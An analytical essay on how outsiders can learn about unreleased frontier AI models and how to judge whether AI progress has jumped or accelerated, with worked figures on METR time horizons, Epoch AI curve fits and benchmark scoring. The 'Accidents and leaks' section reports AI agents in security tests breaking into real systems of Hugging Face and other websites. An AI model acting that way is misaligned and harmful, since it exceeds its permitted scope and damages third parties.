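Laws can force companies to report information they would rather keep private, but the reports often go to officials instead of the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, the requirement most relevant to unreleased models.

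New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A company with billions in sales could easily pay that, so the law relies more on companies wanting to avoid the publicity. Incident reports also reveal only what went wrong, so outsiders won't learn from them about a powerful model that causes no incidents.

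Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It's less clear how far these powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act has an exemption for research that some lawyers argue covers tests before a model goes on the market.

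Outsiders also learned from securities filings. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a stronger statement than it had made in August. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

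### Published results as evidence

Sometimes a company publishes something that no public model was known to be able to produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. It came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. In a post called *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. It had found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude.

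The proof is unusually good evidence because readers can check that it is right without seeing the model or trusting the company. It also shows that by 6 October, and perhaps well before, OpenAI had a system that could produce it.

But a proof has to work only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. If each attempt costs $2,000, a success costs $200,000 on average, compared with $4,000 for a system that succeeds half the time. Both systems could produce the same published proof. Low reliability is tolerable in mathematics because a proof checker can reject the failures automatically. Someone who wants a model to run a company's accounts has no such checker and would find the 1% system useless.

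Companies also choose which successes to announce. The Quantum Insider reported in November that a startup, Physical Superintelligence, had used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The report gives some idea of how long the proof took, but not of how many other problems the system would fail on.

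On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and their statement didn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. Outsiders couldn't check the work directly, so they had to rely on indirect evidence. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards, which they would be unlikely to do for show. The weaknesses are therefore almost certainly real, but "weakness" can mean anything from a slightly faster version of an impractical attack to a working break. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

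### Accidents and leaks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accident gave the public evidence that OpenAI hadn't chosen to publish about unreleased models. METR's president, Chris Painter, later submitted testimony about the accident to the US Senate.

People can learn from an accident only if somebody notices it. The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, and it found three cases in which its models had hacked real websites. Mowshowitz points out that nobody at the company had noticed at the time. Accidents can also make a model look stronger than it is, because the victim may have been poorly defended.

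Leaks depend on what the leaker knows and wants. Before the Axios story about models "far more powerful" than the released ones, leaked information had indicated that Mythos belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models, code-named Capybara, above Opus. The company's later test results supported this fairly specific claim. Claims about how good an unfinished model feels to use are much harder to assess. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but that doesn't mean they can safely describe a new model to a journalist.

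### Proposals for regular measures

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on using AI to do AI research. Experts disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration was, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that increasing automation could cause "major strategic surprise". An investigation like METR's can reduce that risk, but it takes months and covers one company at one point in time.

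*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track continuously. Some are simple, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes to capital such as computing instead of people. Others take more work: experiments that compare people and AI on the same tasks, records of how researchers spend their time, and counts of cases in which AI systems subverted their instructions. No single measure is enough. For example, a company might spend a larger share on computing because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. If its researchers were also spending much less time writing code, the first explanation would be more likely.

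Anthropic began publishing its own measures in September 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that it also released figures to help people follow the pace of AI development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

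The rise is too large to come only from quirks in the grading, but the exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic picked the tasks and its own model graded them. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but researchers still wait weeks for training runs, progress may barely speed up.

The main objection to publishing more is that it could help rivals, which McCandlish raised about METR's evidence. A competitor learns little it can copy from hearing that Claude leads 26% of the work, but a detailed breakdown of computing power could show which research directions a company is prioritizing. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. With so few frontier companies, these totals would still reveal some information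 to rivals. If only three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined total for the other two.

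## What counts as a sudden jump, and whether AI has made one

People can look at the same published scores and disagree about whether AI has improved suddenly. Some of this disagreement is about AI itself, but often people mean different things by "suddenly". One person means that progress is fast, another that it surprised them, and another that it has sped up. All three can be true without a jump.

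### Jumps, speed, slope and surprise

A discontinuity is a jump on a stated measure that is larger than expected from the earlier trend. Researchers usually express its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Checking a claimed discontinuity requires knowing the measure, the earlier trend and the date. The claim "AI made a huge leap in 2024" can't be checked because it doesn't give the measure or the earlier trend.

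The table gives invented scores for four technologies.

| Year | Slow and steady | Fast and steady | Change of slope | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 70 | 20 | 34 |
| 5 | 18 | 90 | 26 | 36 |
| 6 | 20 | 110 | 32 | 38 |

The fast technology gains 20 points every year and never has a discontinuity, because its first three scores are enough to predict the rest. The technology in the last column also gains 20 points in year 4, but it had been gaining two points a year. At that rate, the gain would have taken ten years, so the technology reached its year 4 score nine years early.

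The change of slope is harder to spot. In year 4 that technology is only two years ahead of the old trend, which looks like a small jump. By year 6 it has the score the old trend would have reached in year 12, although no single step gained more than two years on that trend. Someone looking at the data in year 4 has to wait for the next few points to tell a small jump from the start of a steeper trend.

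Surprise depends on the observer's expectations as well as the technology. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a bit less than 20 hours, and added some in case progress had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast was much too low. A jump could have caused her surprise, but so could a smooth trend steeper than the one she started from.

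"Continuous takeoff" is also easily mistaken for slow takeoff. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, defines it as a takeoff in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating past progress, with no single project suddenly getting far ahead of everything before it. Under this definition, even a takeoff that lasted a few months would be continuous if past progress had pointed to one that fast.

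"Continuous" is a poor name for this view because a curve can be continuous in the mathematical sense, meaning it has no breaks, and still be very hard to predict. For example, nobody can tell from the first half of an S-curve where it will level off. A staircase is predictable after three steps, even though it has a break at every step. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose dispute made the word popular, mostly disagree about whether future progress will resemble past progress, so "historical" and "unprecedented" would be clearer labels.

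### Measuring a jump in years

The most developed method comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020. For each new record on a measure, it calculates

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that had reached 600 units and had been improving by two units a year. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A researcher then judges whether the jump is robust, meaning that the old trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation of it.

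The weak point is "earlier yearly rate", because it depends on the kind of curve a researcher fits to the history. Suppose records of 100, 200 and 400 units came ten years apart, and after another ten years somebody reaches 1,600. If the researcher assumes linear growth, the technology gained 300 units in the first 20 years, or 15 a year. At that rate the latest 1,200 units would have taken 80 years, so the jump is 70 years. If the researcher assumes exponential growth, the technology had been doubling every ten years. The latest two doublings would have taken 20 years, so the jump is only 10 years.

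Something like this happened with the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, it was around 400 years early. But those warships had been growing at something closer to a hyperbolic rate, which means that growth kept speeding up so much that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. (Being early by much more was impossible, since the curve ran out about then.)

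Land speed records are ambiguous in a different way, because the size of a jump depends on how the trend is drawn. If a single straight line is fitted to all the records, no car was more than ten years ahead of the trend. If several shorter lines are used instead, there are four jumps of between 12 and 25 years.

### What the historical cases show

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a study of 37 technological trends (Grace gives the number as 38 in her summary). Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five caused robust jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too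 unclear for this to mean much.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers began with developments that they or others suspected of being discontinuous, and even offered a bounty for suggestions. They then looked for measures with enough historical data. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are across technologies.

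The choice of measure also strongly affects whether a technology shows a sudden jump. Measures of one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The first Atlantic cable was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper explosive.

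Important inventions often produced no jump. US deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly when penicillin arrived, and it caused no sudden drop. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, and Grace found this change in growth rate clearer than any jump.

Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The 1987 superconductor worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it's right, people who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, which matters more for planning than the jump itself.

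Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or roughly 10% when rounded up. Excluding printing, technologies with a big discontinuity took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever came later. This implies a chance of about 1% a year.

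Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgements are rougher, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. For AI he raised his estimate from 10% to about 30%, at about 2% a year if it happens, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Others replied that GPT-3 had followed an existing trend in how well larger models predict text, and that OpenAI had simply spent more. If results depend smoothly on spending, a jump in results requires a jump in spending, which outsiders have some chance of seeing coming. I'd put little weight on the 30%, which Sempere says he didn't derive in a principled way, but 10% is a reasonable starting figure for a technology nobody knows anything else about.

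### AI releases measured the same way

AI Impacts looked at two AI trends and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 drew researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on just two earlier years of contest data.

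Ten years of progress is a very demanding standard for today's AI, though, and it makes more sense to measure AI's jumps in months. By METR's older estimate, time horizons doubled every seven months, so ten years is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks, its successor would have to handle tasks of 145,000 hours, about 70 years of full-time work, to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

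Claude Opus 4.6 is a good candidate for a sudden jump. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, that increase should take five months, so the model was about two and a half months early. If they double every seven months, it was about six months early. A linear trend gives an implausible answer. Horizons had risen by five hours in almost seven years, so at that rate the further seven-hour gain came more than nine years early.

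Even the two and a half months may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we take Opus 4.5's five hours as exact, the low end would put Opus 4.6 about two months behind the four-month rate, and the high end would put it a year ahead. With estimates this wide, we can't tell from one release whether AI has jumped, so it's better to look at many releases together.

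### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures. The first two were its own Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which it put on a log scale. The third combined several mathematics tests, from school competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath. The fourth was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing working code.

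Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Two separate lines | One line for each type of model | Reasoning models may start higher, improve faster or both |
| Line with at most one bend | The data decide whether and where | One change of slope |
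| Line with a log term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress that speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

Time horizons were already on a log scale, so even the straight line stands for exponential growth in hours.

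A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always be made to fit past data better, so Epoch scored the curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. For the Capabilities Index, it began with models up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves and compared their predictions with later scores. Then it added one more observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison. The main score was the square root of the average squared error over the next six months, which gives large errors extra weight. Epoch chose the six-month period in advance so that it couldn't pick whichever period gave the most striking result.

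Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One used only releases that set a record, and another used the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either holding the record flat until the next one or drawing a line between records. Drawing a line helps because a company can otherwise seem to progress faster by releasing the same improvements in smaller pieces. Epoch also left out individual releases or blocks of days to see whether the winning curve changed. The main conclusions held up across all four versions of the data.

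On three of the measures, two separate lines predicted scores best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, and after that their scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, reasoning models showed neither the jump nor the faster trend, and a single straight line fitted best.

This is good evidence that progress on the first three measures sped up after 2023. It's weaker evidence for a jump, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one measure. Similarly, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable curves fit past time horizons equally well but give very different forecasts. The pattern Epoch prefers resembles AI Impacts' historical cases, where jumps and changes of slope usually coincided, but the jump was far less than ten years of progress.

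The same question came up about Anthropic's internal models, which METR had found to be improving faster. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader of the published scores suggests that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep would fit them quite well.

### Why the faster trend may be confined to mathematics and programming

The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming. AI companies have targeted these subjects, where a computer can often check the answer. In training by reward, a model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the right answers. No person has to read the work, so the process can be repeated an enormous number of times.

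No program can grade a choice of research direction on the day it is made. A bad choice may take a year to look bad, and by then the researchers may disagree about whether the idea was poor or they carried it out badly. A company can still train a model on experts' opinions, but these are expensive and sometimes wrong.

WeirdML has answers a program can check, so its straight line needs another explanation. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't concentrated on working under such tight limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models and might have missed a bend in the line, so I wouldn't conclude much from this one exception.

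More direct evidence came in November 2026, when METR tried AI models on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

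These results show that the models were weaker at such work in late 2026. They don't show how fast the models were improving at it, which would take results from at least two dates. The models could have been improving just as quickly at this work as at the work they did better. In METR's update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better on hard-to-score tasks too.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on everyday research is also slower. He compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal horizons based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about 18 months,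 which is large but hardly a reason to ignore the trend. But he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the delay would be getting longer.

His comparison uses extrapolations, and METR's own measurements of those models might have been lower. The companies also chose their tasks differently. Still, real work inside the companies is closer than a benchmark to what most people want to know about, and four months of slower growth there is a reason not to assume that the steep trend applies to everything.

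### METR's November 2026 figures

Progress remained very fast on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

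A doubling every 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, had already estimated about the same rate. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward made up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November estimate does not yet show this slowdown.

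The change seems to have come in stages. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. The latest figure is about 110 days. He had thought much larger training runs might produce a leap to eight-hour tasks by that August. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

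These rates are more reliable than the time horizons they are calculated from. ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to finish each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

If METR's human task times are all half what they should be, every model's true horizon is twice the published figure, but the doubling time is the same. A published rise from one hour to four is really a rise from two hours to eight, and both are two doublings over the same period. On a log chart, correcting the error moves the whole line up without making it steeper.

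An error that grows with task length would change the slope, though. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make its times for long tasks too short. METR estimates that the horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a little over six doublings in 32 months, or one every 5.1 months. If tasks of several hours take ordinary professionals twice as long as METR recorded, the horizon doubled once more in that period, and the doubling time falls to 4.4 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

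Errors in the analysis can also affect recent models more than old ones. METR (2026) explained in March that its results had become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved nearly all of the tasks. Correcting one mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. But 20% is only about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the current rate. A mistake would have to be much bigger to make threefold growth look tenfold.

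### Whether capability has a natural unit

All of these results depend on a scale, and nobody has shown that any scale for AI capability has equal steps. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but test scores don't work like that. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be odd to say they are 50% better, or that going from four to six is the same improvement as going from two to four.

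The spacing between models on Epoch's Capabilities Index also depends partly on an assumed formula for how test scores rise with capability. A different formula could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. This is more of a worry than Epoch's change to the convention for labelling the scale, which raised GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150 but is harmless in itself.

Time horizons may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is a real unit, because an hour of task length needn't represent a fixed amount of capability. If it did, the seven-hour improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be greater than all the progress in AI from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of only five hours. Few people would accept that. The time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder, whether they are children learning arithmetic or programmers. In that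 case, steady improvement in a model would produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

So whether progress looks like a straight line or a rising curve can depend partly on the scale. For any measure that keeps going up, someone can make another that ranks the models in the same order but rises in a straight line, by stretching the scale where progress was slow and squeezing it where progress was fast. AI Impacts' jump sizes have the same weakness because they depend on the earlier rate of progress, as the *Great Eastern* shows.

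A sharp bend is harder to explain away. Let x be a model's score, and let g(x) be the score on some other scale that ranks models the same way. By the chain rule,

speed on the new scale = g′(x) × speed on the old scale

Here g′(x) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at score x. The score is almost the same just before and just after a bend, so if g is smooth, the stretch is almost the same too and cancels out when we compare the two speeds. A sudden tripling of speed on the old scale is therefore a sudden tripling on the new one. Only a scale with its own kink at that score could create or hide the bend.

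There are reasons to suspect such kinks around 2024. Many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Harder tests can also be better at separating models of similar ability, so that a small improvement raises the score a lot. If Epoch's index doesn't correct for this perfectly, it could show steady progress as a bend. That would explain the straight line on WeirdML, where Epoch used the same test throughout.

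For time horizons, the speed-up may come partly from tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range, which Nguyen and Fithian found differ little in difficulty. A steadily improving model would move through that range quickly, and the leading models were passing through it in 2023 and 2024. But growth should then have slowed once models got past 30 minutes, and it kept getting faster, so this can't be the whole explanation. The growth isn't built into the method either, because release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that it is exponential.

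The data also can't show how sharp the bend was. A sudden tripling would still appear on a different scale, but a gradual one over two years might not, and Epoch's smooth curves predicted almost as well as its broken lines. I think the speed-up is probably real for work in mathematics and programming that can be checked, since the horizon data are hard to explain otherwise. I'm much less certain that the speed-up was by a factor of two to three, or that there was a one-off jump.

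Some claims don't need a scale with equal steps. If one model reliably does better than another at a task, it still ranks higher after any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order. Whether a model can do a given piece of work, how often it succeeds and how much it costs don't depend on the scale. A claim that one company reached a certain score five months before another doesn't depend on it either, because it compares times instead of scores.

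Another way to judge a jump, which doesn't require estimating the earlier rate of progress, is to count how long anyone else takes to match it. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. Developers of open-weight models have recently needed roughly four to ten months to match the best closed models, depending on the test. Followers have help, since they know the result is possible and can sometimes learn from the leader's outputs. But an AI model decades ahead of its time would presumably have kept its lead for longer than ten months.

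## Why steady improvement can look sudden

A model can improve at an even pace and still go from failing at a job to doing it reliably within one or two releases. This threshold effect occurs when a small gain takes the model past a level needed for success, causing a large change in results or use. The threshold may be set by the task, by how testers score it, or by what a customer would otherwise pay for the work.

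### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is *r*^50. The table also gives the chances for shorter and longer tasks.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
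| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Three people using the same model can see its progress differently. As its reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%, someone with 50-step jobs sees it go from nearly useless to mostly successful. Someone with ten-step jobs already found it fairly good and sees it get better. Someone with 200-step jobs still thinks it's hopeless.

A four-percentage-point rise in a model's reliability on each step, from 95% to 99%, cuts its error rate by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete without error half the time. That number is about 14 at 95% reliability, 34 at 98%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So if a model's error rate halves at regular intervals, the length of task it can handle doubles at the same intervals, much as METR's time horizons have done.

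The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model like this for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant risk implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR measured. But for four-hour tasks it implies 6% success, while METR's fitted curve gives about 20%. Compounding errors therefore seem to explain a lot, though AI models do better on long tasks than a constant risk predicts.

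One likely reason is that models can catch and fix their own mistakes. A model that gets 5% of steps wrong but fixes half of those errors has an effective error rate of 2.5% and finishes a 50-step task 28% of the time. If it learns to fix 90% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.5% and it finishes 78% of the time, even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The best completion rate rose from zero to 30%, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16, for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22.

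If all the steps were equally hard and a model stopped at its first failure, those averages would imply that the success rate per step rose from about 95.3% to 97.6%, halving the error rate. Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6 would complete every step in 21% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 46%. Both models finished less often than that, perhaps because the later steps are harder, although ten attempts each is too few to be sure. Anyone following the average number of steps completed could have anticipated a full completion.

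### The S-shaped relation between ability and score

Most benchmarks don't need 50 things to go right in a row, but their scores can still speed up and slow down while ability rises evenly. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it has to flatten at both ends. Researchers often describe this with the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its tasks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

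Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Turning the formula round gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = k(a − d)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. If the logistic curve is right and ability rises at a constant rate, the log-odds rise in a straight line. An increase of one unit takes a model from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. All three steps represent the same gain in ability, though the middle one would get the most attention.

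In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that raising a score from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as raising it from 10% to 20%. These are gains of 0.7 and 0.8 in log-odds, so treating each doubling as an equal advance works well for low scores. It doesn't work for higher scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

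FrontierMath is a good example because its scores have covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. It consists of several hundred original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, the best score was 2.0% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd gives 94% for September 2026.

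In log-odds, those scores are −3.9, −0.4 and 2.8. The raw score rose by 3.2 points a month in 2025 and 6.3 points a month in 2026, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. The log-odds rose by 0.29 a month and then 0.37, which is only about a quarter faster.

That nearly steady climb depends heavily on the first score, though. OpenAI had announced 24% for o3, so by the start of 2025 the public knew of a much better result than 2%. The next table shows how the climb changes with the starting score, counting a full year to the end of 2025 in each case.

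| Score at the start of 2025 | Gain in log-odds per month, 2025 | Gain per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the best before o3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 24%, o3 in OpenAI's own test | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 18.7%, o3's best score in Epoch's tests | 0.09 | 0.37 |

With a starting score of 24%, progress in 2026 was almost six times as fast as in 2025. This ratio depends on the starting score, even though the later models' results stay the same. Both 24% and 2% are defensible starting scores. The 24% was the best disclosed result, but it came from o3, which customers couldn't use until April 2025, so 2% is closer to what they could get from a model in January.

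The move from 2% to 24% is a gain of 2.7 units of log-odds, almost as much as in the first eight or nine months of 2026. With Epoch's lower score for o3, the gain is still 2.4. So o3's jump was large even after allowing for the S-shaped curve. But because of that curve, the long wait near zero and the later rapid rise towards 94% are weak evidence of acceleration by themselves.

Test settings also affect scores. OpenAI said that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved over 32% of the problems when it could use the programming language Python. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that Epoch got 11% from the same model with its own software. The difference is 1.3 units of log-odds, or more than four months of progress at the rate in the table's first row. A chart that mixes company and independent results can easily show a jump or a lull that comes from the change of tester.

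Epoch AI also changed the test between the last two scores. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The 41% score comes from the old version and the 94% score from the new one, so they don't form a single series.

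If a third of the old problems had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. On the sound problems alone, 40.7% becomes 61% and 2% becomes 3%. The log-odds then rise by 0.33 a month in 2025 and 0.27 a month in 2026, so progress slowed slightly. But if the series starts from o3's 24%, which becomes 36%, progress still sped up about threefold. These rough estimates assume that the errors affected easy and hard problems equally, which nobody has shown. Three published scores can't settle whether progress sped up when the answer depends this much on how an analyst adjusts them.

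### Scoring without partial credit

A test can make gradual improvement look sudden if it gives no credit for partly correct answers. For example, a grader might give one mark for an eight-digit answer if every digit is right, and nothing otherwise.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 5.6 | 6% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 43% |
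| 98% | 7.8 | 85% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the 50-step task, but here the grader chose the threshold. Scoring the same answers digit by digit would show a gradual rise. Requiring every digit to be correct also makes the first model look worse than it is. It gets half the digits right, but would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such questions.

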